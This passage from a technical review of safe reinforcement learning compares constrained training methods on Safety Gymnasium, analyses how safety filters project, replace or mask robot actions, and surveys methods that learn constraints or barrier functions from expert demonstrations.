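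Hao and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to brake before an obstacle. From 15 starting states, their policy always stopped in time, and its driving cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also always stopped in time, but its driving cost was 39% above the optimum. The policies from PPO-Lagrangian, a common Lagrangian method, and from two other methods failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

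### Results on Safety Gymnasium

In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with separate rewards and costs. Most recent comparisons use its successor, Safety Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. In Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurs cost for entering hazardous areas. In its locomotion tasks, a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on total cost per episode is 25. A step in violation normally costs 1, so the limit allows violations on 2.5% of the steps in a full episode.

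Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks, with ten million training steps each. The table gives return (total reward) and cost for four of the methods over the last fifth of training. CPPO-PID is the Lagrangian method with a PID controller.

| Method | PointGoal, return / cost | CarGoal, return / cost | Ant, return / cost | Hopper, return / cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
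| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 / 22.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 |
| CPO | 22.6 / 26.9 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| CSPO | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 |

Of these four, only CSPO stayed within the limit on every task shown. The other three exceeded it slightly, but CPPO-PID earned very little reward on the two navigation tasks.

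Costs varied widely between episodes even when the average was this close to the limit. Liu and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each method after training. On CarGoal, a Lagrangian method with a PID controller had an average cost of 23.1, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 24.6. Because costs can't be negative, at least one episode must have had a cost of 49 or more. CPO averaged 29.6 with a standard deviation of 108.5, so at least one of its episodes must have had a cost above 400. One version of their own method had a lower average cost of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 18.5, but its reward was also lower, at 31.8 compared with 34.8 for the PID method.

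Hao and colleagues measured how often episodes violated the constraints during the last tenth of training. On PointGoal, the violation rate was 50% for CPO, 47% for PPO-Lagrangian and 4.9% for their method, which also had the highest return. On RacecarGoal, their method had a lower violation rate than CPO (4.5% compared with 26%) but also a lower return (13.9 compared with 17.7).

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. CPO's return on CarGoal was 26.7 with ten million training steps in Belouadah and colleagues' experiment, but 12.1 with three million in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may need more steps.

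None of these methods prevents violations while the policy is still learning. Over ten million steps, or 10,000 full episodes, a learner that kept its average cost at exactly 25 per episode would still spend 250,000 steps in violation. Learners also exceed the limit for long stretches. On three locomotion tasks, Belouadah and colleagues found that CSPO took an average of about 47,000 to 149,000 steps to bring its average cost back under the limit, depending on the task and on how sensitive the cost was to changes in the policy. Two ways to avoid new violations are to learn only from recorded runs, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does, and to train behind a safety filter.

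### When an average is enough

The expected-cost approach needs no model of the dynamics, and it trains the cost critic in the same way as the reward critic, so it can be tried wherever ordinary reinforcement learning works. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which applies the approach to vision-language-action models, networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Needing no model is useful here because nobody could write down the equations of motion for everything such a robot might see.

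Some costs, such as battery wear and energy use, also matter mainly as totals. The designer still has to choose the limit, and Ganai and colleagues note that this takes tuning or prior knowledge of the task.

Even the promise about average cost can fail, because the program estimates costs from limited samples with imperfect networks. *Physical AI* concludes that a robot still needs protection at run time, although constrained training reduces how often that protection intervenes.

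Some budgets, such as the charge in a drone's battery, must not be exceeded in any run. Yu and colleagues show how to express such a budget as a reachability constraint. The designer adds the remaining budget to the state and treats any state where that budget is negative as a failure. The drone must then avoid running out of charge on each flight, just as the car must avoid the wall on each approach.

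## Does a safety filter hold a learning agent back?

A safety filter can prevent violations from the first step of training, which a limit on average cost can't do. In 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that an ideal filter has no effect on the reward that a learner finally reaches. Many researchers have suspected that filters hold learning back, because a learner that can't try an unsafe action can't find out what reward it would have brought. The policy may also keep proposing actions that the filter has to override, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. Real filters are not ideal, and how much they hold a learner back depends on how they correct actions and how much of the maximal safe set they cover.

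### Replacing, projecting and masking

Suppose the car is 41 m from the wall at 20 m/s, its brakes can deliver up to 5 m/s², and a filter checks its actions ten times a second. The car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more to remain in the maximal safe set until the next check. The policy proposes braking at 1 m/s².

*Action replacement* discards the proposal and uses a safe action instead. This can be the backup policy's choice, here 5 m/s², or a random value between 2.5 and 5 m/s². *Action projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here 2.5 m/s². The quadratic program in a barrier function filter does this.

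*Action masking* prevents the policy from proposing unsafe actions. Suppose the policy chooses from a list and would coast with probability 60%, brake gently with 30% and brake fully with 10%. If coasting is unsafe, the mask removes it and raises the probability of gentle braking to 75% and full braking to 25%. When the action is a continuous number, a mask can rescale the policy's whole range to fit the safe range, so that 1 on a scale from 0 to 5 becomes 3 on a scale from 2.5 to 5.

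*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 earlier papers into these categories. In one of the earliest, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) built a *shield*. The learner ranks several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that satisfies a set of logical rules about what must always or eventually happen. The time needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so it suits only small problems with finitely many states.

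Each kind of correction changes what the learner experiences. Projection turns every weak proposal into 2.5 m/s², so the learner gets a lot of experience at the edge of the safe range and less inside it. Projection also leaves the car with almost no margin, so the car has to brake almost fully at the next check. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left projection with very few safe actions.

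They compared the three methods on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They used five learning algorithms, with ten runs each. All the filters used the same controlled-invariant set, so any differences between them came from how they corrected actions. None of the filtered learners violated a constraint, while the unfiltered ones still did after training had converged. On the drone, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least.

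Performance also depended on what the program recorded after a correction. It can credit the result to the proposed 1 m/s², to the executed 2.5 m/s², or to the proposal with a penalty subtracted for the intervention. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and these learners beat the average of the unfiltered ones. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, possibly because a replacement can be very different from anything the policy would have chosen.

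Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or something similar, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution. But both of their tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe resting point, so their experiments don't show what happens when the reward encourages the agent to approach unsafe states.

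### In the environment or in the policy

A programmer who uses projection can make the filter part of the environment or the last layer of the policy network. If it is part of the environment, the learner proposes 1 m/s², observes the result of the filter's 2.5 m/s², and needs no changes to its algorithm. If it is the last layer, training also calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action, which seems more informative.

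Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, proved that the best achievable reward is the same in both cases if the safe actions form a convex set. For some algorithms that use randomised policies and a critic that rates only states, the training updates are also identical. The two cases differ for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

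The paper calls the difficulty *action aliasing*. The filter changes proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², so they all have the same result. Suppose the best action is 4 m/s². A policy that proposes 1 m/s² gains nothing by proposing slightly more, so training gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the proposal. When the filter is inside the policy, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is exactly zero here. With several inputs, only the part of the derivative perpendicular to the boundary is zero, although more of it is zero at a corner.

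When the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic would also be flat below 2.5 m/s². But a real critic is an approximation, so it may slope toward the better actions and help the policy escape the flat region.

Both versions can penalize the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. If the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the penalty has a weight of 1, the penalty is 2.25 for proposing 1 m/s² and 0.25 for proposing 2 m/s², so training pushes the policy to brake harder. If the filter is inside the policy, the program can add this penalty directly to the training objective, but this moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the set of safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues suggest training a second critic to predict future penalties, which can move proposals further inside the set.

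They tested all of these on four tasks with TD3, a common algorithm for deterministic policies. The table gives average returns (closer to zero is better). The columns with penalties use the best of four penalty weights, and the last of these also uses the better of the two remedies.

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with better remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
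| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Running a heat pump and battery | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter inside the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks without a remedy, but at least competitive on all four with one. Results varied widely between runs, though, and choosing the best weight afterwards makes the remedies look better than they are. Training with the filter inside the policy also took roughly 4 to 12 times as long.

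A penalty changes the goal of training and can make the policy too cautious. On the heat pump task, with the filter in the environment, a penalty weight of 2 eliminated all interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −20.9. The best policy on that task still needed about 12 interventions per run, so frequent interventions do not by themselves mean that a policy performs badly.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

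Oh and colleagues consider a learner that must maximise its expected reward while avoiding the failure set with probability one. They treat the filter φ as part of the environment. When the learner proposes action u in state x, the filter executes φ(x,u), and the learner receives the resulting reward and next state. The filter is perfect, so it intervenes only when necessary to keep the system in the maximal safe set.

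They proved that with such a filter the system never leaves the maximal safe set during training, even while the policy is random. A learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it, because a filter with fixed rules is a fixed part of the environment. When run through the same filter, the resulting policy gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

The proof that no reward is lost is short. Let J(x) be the largest total reward that a learner can expect from state x behind the filter, with later rewards discounted by γ. It satisfies

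J(x) = max_u { r(x, φ(x,u)) + γ E[J(x′)] },

where x′ is the state that follows the executed action. For the car at 41 m, the filter turns proposals from 0 to 5 m/s² into actions from 2.5 to 5 m/s², which are exactly the safe ones. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action, so the best safe policy satisfies the same equation. The equation has only one solution when γ is below one, so both earn the same reward. A policy that comes within some small amount of the best reward behind the filter is also within that amount of the best safe policy.

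A perfect filter blocks only actions that no safe policy could use, so it doesn't prevent useful exploration. Repeated overrides don't reduce the final reward either. If the designer penalizes jerky driving, the penalty applies to the actions the filter executes, and the learner can change its proposals to avoid it. However, the policy never has to become safe on its own, so it still needs the filter after training.

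The theorem assumes that every training run starts inside the maximal safe set and that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time. The filter must also use the exact maximal safe set, which is much harder to obtain for a system too large for a grid. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes or whether a given algorithm finds the best policy. Action aliasing is one reason an algorithm might not find it.

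### Approximate filters on Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside the walls. The robot observed 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute the safety value function on a grid, so the researchers used two million simulated steps to train a backup policy and a network that approximates the function.

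They built two filters from these networks. The first switched to the backup policy when the value network's prediction was too low. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated robot reached a safe stop. This robot is safe once it has stopped, so errors in the networks can make the second filter too cautious but can't make it unsafe, provided the simulation is accurate.

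The simulation filter had no violations in five runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and five of 150,000 steps on Circle. The value filter had some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. On Goal, both filtered learners earned about as much reward as the unfiltered one. CPO earned less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the learner with the simulation filter improved fastest and finished with the highest reward, even compared with CPO trained to convergence. Oh and colleagues suggest that without the filter, high speeds near the wall would have caused many crashes, and that the filter let the learner spend its time on useful driving.

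These results show that a filter can speed up learning, but they don't test the theorem exactly because neither filter was perfect. The violation counts also exclude the two million steps used earlier to train the backup policy. That training would have to be done in a simulator if failures had serious consequences.

### What an imperfect filter costs

A filter that is too cautious can permanently reduce the reward. Suppose the car starts 200 m from the wall, has a top speed of 20 m/s, and earns more the sooner it stops at the wall. With a perfect filter, it can drive at full speed for 8 s and then brake for 4 s, so the trip takes 12 s. If the filter assumes braking of only 2 m/s², the car has to start braking 100 m from the wall, and the trip takes at least 15 s no matter how long the agent trains.

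The same filter would not lower the best achievable reward if the reward function favoured a gentle stop at 1.5 m/s², because the best policy would then stay within the smaller safe set. An imperfect filter therefore preserves the best achievable reward as long as it permits at least one of the best safe policies.

A filter that is too permissive lets failures through, as the value filter did on Safety Gymnasium. Engineers often prefer a filter that is too restrictive, and then try to enlarge the safe set while keeping the proof of safety.

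### Learning a better way back to safety

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that learns the backup policy. It uses a backup barrier function, whose safe set contains only the states from which the simulated backup policy reaches a small base set in time.

In the first phase, the engineer finds a base set around a steady condition, such as driving straight down the middle of a lane, and proves that a simple controller can keep the system in it. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to reach this set. A run scores β^N if the system arrives safely after N steps, and zero if it fails or never arrives. With β = 0.99, arriving after 10 steps scores 0.90 and arriving after 100 steps scores 0.37. Arriving quickly matters because the filter simulates only a limited time ahead.

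The filter simulates the learned backup policy at every state it checks, so nobody has to verify the policy. If the policy is poor, the safe set will be small, but the system will still be safe inside it.

The second phase keeps the backup policy fixed and trains the task policy with the filter as its last layer. This layer projects every proposed action onto the nearest action that preserves a safe way back to the base set, so safety doesn't depend on how well the task policy learns. Training can find the best policy that the backup policy permits, but this may be worse than the best safe policy.

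The first test used a simulated vehicle with three state variables, which had to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. The learned backup policy enlarged the set of recoverable states by about 40% compared with a hand-designed one, and reduced the sideways tracking error from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. In a separate test with a longer simulation, the learned set covered 98% of the maximal safe set on the slice the researchers compared with a grid solution.

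The second test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to fly a vertical loop whose top is at 3.5 m, under a ceiling at 3 m, so some tracking error was unavoidable. The learned backup policy recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, and the hand-designed one from 60%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes:

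| Method | Typical position error | Episodes without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian method | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| High-order barrier filter | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.59 m | 100% |

Comparing the last two rows is the most informative because only the backup policy differs. The high-order barrier filter was at a disadvantage here because its condition let it correct the thrust but not the rotation. The large penalty came close to perfect safety but still allowed about ten failures in 10,000 episodes.

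PS2-RL also handled extra constraints without much more computation. Adding a wall on each side raised the number of inequalities in the projection from 110 to 312, but training the second phase took only 13% longer, at 14.4 hours on one graphics card. Each decision took 0.82 ms, and the quadrotor again violated no constraints. The computation needed to simulate the backup policy grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the computation for a grid grows exponentially.

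In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to avoid solving an optimization problem for each decision. They use a formula to calculate a set of candidate corrections, then choose the closest one that meets every constraint. The set has one candidate for each constraint and one for each group of constraints equal in size to the number of inputs. Ten constraints and two inputs give 55 candidates, but the quadrotor's 312 inequalities and four inputs would give about 390 million. The method also requires a valid barrier function in advance, and Zhao and colleagues trained their networks to imitate an existing controller and did not use reinforcement learning.

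PS2-RL's guarantee holds only if the dynamics are known and deterministic and every run starts in a state the backup policy can recover from. A gust of wind or a weak motor could make a real quadrotor miss the base set that the simulated one reached. The researchers have not yet tested the method on hardware and leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

### Taking the filter away

PS2-RL also tested the trained quadrotor policy without the projection layer, and no episode was safe. The task rewards the policy for following a path that goes through the ceiling, and during training the layer had always stopped the quadrotor from following it there. When a policy was trained without the layer and the layer was added afterwards, it was completely safe, but its tracking was 41% to 45% worse. Training with the layer therefore improved performance but left the policy dependent on it.

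In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) try to train policies that no longer need a filter. They work with humanoid robots, whose limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of their own state make it hard to run a filter. During training in simulation, a barrier function filter corrects unsafe actions, and an extra reward term encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction.

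The filter uses a simplified model in which the robot's position q changes at exactly the commanded velocity v. With one constraint, the quadratic program then reduces to a formula:

v_safe = v + max{0, −αh − ∇h · v} ∇h / ‖∇h‖².

If the robot is 1 m from a wall and walks toward it at 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces its speed to 0.5 m/s, with h equal to the distance and α = 0.5 per second. This calculation takes little enough compute to run in many simulations at once.

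A simulator moves in steps of length Δt, while the barrier condition assumes continuous time. Yang and colleagues proved that after k steps

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q_0) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. For a flat wall, μ is zero. For a curved obstacle, h can fall slightly below zero, but the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. The bound assumes that the robot stays in a bounded region and that αΔt is at most one.

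Yang and colleagues transferred the trained policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running, even under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. This is good evidence that a policy can learn from a filter to avoid danger and keep doing so on a real robot. It isn't a proof, because the bound covers the simplified model with the filter on, and the real robot is more complex and ran without the filter.

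Markgraf and colleagues' results also suggest caution about removing filters. On their drone task, with the filter in the environment, even the strongest penalty only reduced interventions from an average of 194 per run to 46, so the policy still often proposed unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that safety is guaranteed only while the filter remains between the policy and the machine.

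## What does a constraint learned from demonstrations represent?

The safety filters in the previous sections all need someone to specify the failure set. This is hard for some hazards, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives tailgating as an example. People also forget to mention constraints that seem obvious. Someone who asks a household robot to make toast, for instance, is unlikely to add that it must not break the plates (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*). Human experts already respect such constraints, so inverse constraint learning tries to infer them from recordings of experts' behavior.

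Another option is to learn a penalty as part of the reward, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a penalty may not carry over to a new task. Suppose experts never drive across a lawn, and a program records this as a penalty of 10 points. If the next task gives 20 points for taking the shortest route, a robot will cross the lawn. A constraint would forbid crossing it regardless of the reward.

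### Routes that would have been cheaper

Suppose an expert walks 14 m around a patch of ground to reach a goal 10 m away. The straight path was shorter, so at least one point on it must be forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It divides the space into cells and samples trajectories that cost less than the expert's and obey the known dynamics and actuator limits. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A solver then looks for values that satisfy

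Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration, and Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.

A cell that no expert entered may therefore still be safe. The program tests each cell in turn by marking it safe and checking whether a solution still exists. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

A 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations visited all but eight cells, which reduced the number to 256. The trajectories that scored better than the demonstrations on the task objective reduced it to three. More demonstrations would not have helped, because no task had a better-scoring path through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

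If a trajectory through ten unvisited cells does better than the expert's on the expert's own objective, this shows only that at least one of those cells is unsafe. To identify a particular state as unsafe, the program needs a trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe, so the trajectory must enter the unsafe set in one step and leave it in the next. Chou and colleagues proved that only states within one step of the boundary can therefore be identified with certainty. For a vehicle that moves 2 m per step, these are the outer 2 m of an obstacle. The demonstrations may not reveal all of that. If the objective is to minimize path length, an expert's straight stretches reveal nothing, because no path is shorter than a straight line.

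### The constraint that best explains the data

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They assume that experts usually, but not always, choose trajectories with high reward. Under a constraint C, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ | C) = e^(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise,

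where Z(C) is the sum of e^(R(ξ)) over all trajectories that obey C. Forbidding some trajectories makes the remaining ones more probable. The most likely constraint therefore permits every demonstration and rules out as much of the other probability as possible.

For example, suppose without any constraint, drivers would take the main road with probability 70%, a side road with 28% and a long detour with 2%. In the recordings, everyone takes the side road. Forbidding the main road raises the probability of the side road to 93%. Forbidding the detour as well raises it to 100%, so a program that only maximised the probability of the recorded routes would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. On their measure, forbidding the detour improves the fit by only 0.07, which is below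 the threshold of 0.1 in their main tests.

In a test on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but also marked three cells outside it as forbidden. In a simulated grid world, it produced many false constraints when a low threshold was combined with fewer than ten demonstrations.

Later papers extended the approach. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows random dynamics and also infers how much risk the expert tolerates. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles continuous states. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on what must happen over time, such as keeping a peg in stable contact with a surface. Policies trained with these constraints had an average violation rate of 7.8% in new environments.

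### A game over several tasks

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game between policies and a constraint, and both can be neural networks. Each round has two steps:

1. For each task k, train a policy π_k to maximise that task's reward while respecting the current constraint.
2. Choose a new constraint c that maximises Σ_k [J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c)], where π_k^E is the expert's policy and J is the total cost that c assigns to a policy's behaviour.

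If the trained policies cut a corner that the experts never cut, the new constraint assigns a high cost to that corner, and the next policies avoid it. Kim and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidate constraints.

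This guarantee concerns the policy, so the learned constraint may still differ from the true one. Their condition for identifying the true constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. On a 9 × 9 grid with eight possible moves, that is 648 experts.

A constraint learned from only one task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot that had ten tasks in a maze. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, because a corridor that one expert had no reason to use was often on another expert's route.

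### Why an ideal learner recovers the tube

Qadri and colleagues proved that this game would recover the backward reachable tube, not the failure set, if every step worked perfectly. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so no safe driver is ever 30 m from the wall at that speed. It is therefore impossible to tell from the recordings whether the driver's rule was to avoid the wall or to avoid every state from which hitting it is inevitable.

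More data from safe drivers would not show whether they are avoiding the failure set or the tube. Entering the tube leads to failure, so a driver who never fails must also stay out of the tube. Staying out of the tube is also enough to prevent failure, because the tube contains the failure set. The two rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, and the best policy is the same under both for any reward.

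The proof that an ideal learner recovers the tube assumes that the expert and the learner both get a bonus for varied behaviour, so each visits every state that its constraints allow with some probability. It then has four steps:

1. The learner starts without a constraint, so it visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert visits every state outside the tube with some probability, and never visits a state inside it.
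3. A classifier learns to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier is c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)), where ρ(s) measures how often each of them visits state s.
4. Inside the tube, ρ_expert is zero, so c is infinite. Outside it, c is finite. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube.

The second step is the weak point because the classifier gives an infinite cost to any state that the expert never visited, so it treats a safe state that is missing from the data like a doomed one. Qadri and colleagues note that a single expert is unlikely to cover the whole safe region, but that demonstrations of many tasks cover more of it. Disturbances can cause the opposite error. An expert who bets that the road will be dry may pass unharmed through a state inside the tube, and the learned set would then leave out that state.

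Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The car's state was its position and heading. An agile version could reverse at a speed of up to 0.9, and a sluggish one at only 0.1. Disturbances could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The researchers trained experts that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran five rounds of the game and compared the learned sets with tubes that a reachability solver had computed on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid.

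The learned sets resembled the computed tubes. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited. The sluggish car's tube was clearly larger than the agile car's, which was almost identical to the obstacle. Earlier experiments mostly used agile systems, which may explain why researchers thought they were recovering the failure set.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

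A tube depends on the vehicle as well as the obstacle. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. A learner with perfect data would infer p ≥ v²/16 from demonstrations in the car and p ≥ v²/8 from demonstrations in the truck.

The truck's constraint makes the car too cautious. The car has to start braking 50 m from the wall and takes 5 s to stop. Under its own constraint, it could hold its speed for another 25 m and stop at the wall in 3.75 s.

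Whether the car's constraint is safe for the truck depends on how the engineer uses it. Suppose a filter lets the truck's driver do anything until the truck is about to enter the car's forbidden set. At 20 m/s, the filter starts full braking 25 m from the wall, and the truck still hits the wall at about 14 m/s. The set p ≥ v²/16 is not controlled-invariant for the truck, so it can't serve as the truck's safe set.

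The same constraint can work if a learner trains a truck policy that must never enter the forbidden set. Under full braking, the truck's distance to the wall shrinks at v metres per second, but the distance the constraint requires, v²/16, shrinks only half as fast. The policy therefore has to start braking early. At 20 m/s, it must brake no later than 50 m from the wall, which is the truck's own stopping distance.

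Qadri and colleagues write that a policy trained this way would avoid some states from which the truck, the less agile vehicle, could stay safe. But this shouldn't happen if the car can do everything the truck can. Any state from which the car can't stay safe is then also unsafe for the truck, so the truck loses nothing by avoiding it.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the car and the truck, this gives the car's tube, which still includes much more than the wall. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the constraint can depend on distance but not on speed, slow drivers provide safe examples right up to the wall, and only positions beyond it remain unvisited. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments,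 the constraint could depend only on a simulated robot's position, and the game recovered the true boundary. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) instead splits the expert's reward into a task part and a constraint part, and reuses the constraint part when, for example, a robot has to carry a different object on a tray.

A recovered failure set applies to any vehicle, but using it for a new vehicle requires computing that vehicle's tube from a model. A learned tube makes that computation unnecessary for the vehicle used in the demonstrations.

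### Barrier functions from expert data

Demonstrations can also be used to learn a control barrier function. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one and prove that it keeps the system safe, but they need the system's dynamics and a region already known to be free of failures. Their method therefore learns how to avoid failures that have already been defined.

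The method draws a small ball around each demonstrated state and keeps the learned safe set inside these balls. It requires h to be positive and satisfy the barrier condition at the demonstrated states. It also samples states in a thin layer around the balls and requires h to be negative at each one. A limit on how fast h can change then extends these requirements to the states between the samples. For example, if h is at most −0.5 at every sample in the layer and changes by at most 2 per metre, it is negative throughout the layer as long as every point in the layer is less than 0.25 m from a sample.

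As with a grid, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The safe set can't extend beyond the neighbourhood of the demonstrations. Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions on a problem with two state variables. They also tested the method on two drones that had to avoid each other, and some of the demonstrations came from people playing a video game.

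Yang and Sibai's method doesn't require knowing the failure set, but it gives up the guarantee. They start with a controller that performs the task but ignores safety, and infer a constraint from where the experts' behavior differs from the controller's. They use this constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural barrier function on the labels. They compared this barrier function with one trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, a follow-up to Robey and colleagues' method that treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that succeeded.

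| System | Inferred labels, collisions / successes | True labels | ROCBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car, square obstacle | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Drone near the ground | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

The first two columns differ only in the labels, so the gap between them measures the harm done by wrong labels. It is small for the first three systems, but the drone crashed about eleven times as often with inferred labels. A slower version of the training reduced its collisions to 9.3%. The results also depended heavily on the threshold above which the program labels a state unsafe.

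Robots can also infer constraints from each other while they work. When a robot's safety filter makes it swerve, the correction gives information about the constraint that caused it. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method for inferring constraints from filtered actions converges, gives conditions under which the constraints can be inferred, and tests the method on four-legged robots.

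### Few, imperfect or overcautious demonstrations

When demonstrations are few, simulation can supply some of the missing unsafe examples. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, then uses it to simulate small changes to the expert's actions. It treats a changed trajectory as unsafe if the model predicts a higher total reward than the expert's. If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, such a trajectory must violate the constraint somewhere. But the model is trained only on the demonstrations, so its predictions are less reliable further from them.

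Like this method, ICSDICE trains on data that may include violations. In four simulated mazes, the area that both the learned and the true constraint forbid, divided by the area that at least one of them forbids, averaged 0.71 for this method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, policies trained with this method's constraint committed 35% to 97% fewer violations. In a simpler test, the program was given the fact that the constraint was a straight boundary and had to find its position from one demonstration. The true boundary was at −3. The program put it at −2.98 for one robot but at −2.05 for another, which would needlessly forbid a strip almost one unit wide.

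Demonstrations from imperfect experts give weaker evidence about the constraint. If an expert's route may be up to 10% longer than the best one, a 110 m route shows only that routes shorter than 100 m are forbidden. Chou and colleagues tested their method on people in a driving simulator and treated trajectories as less likely to be unsafe if their cost was only slightly lower than the driver's. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions and did not recover the true constraint exactly, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe.

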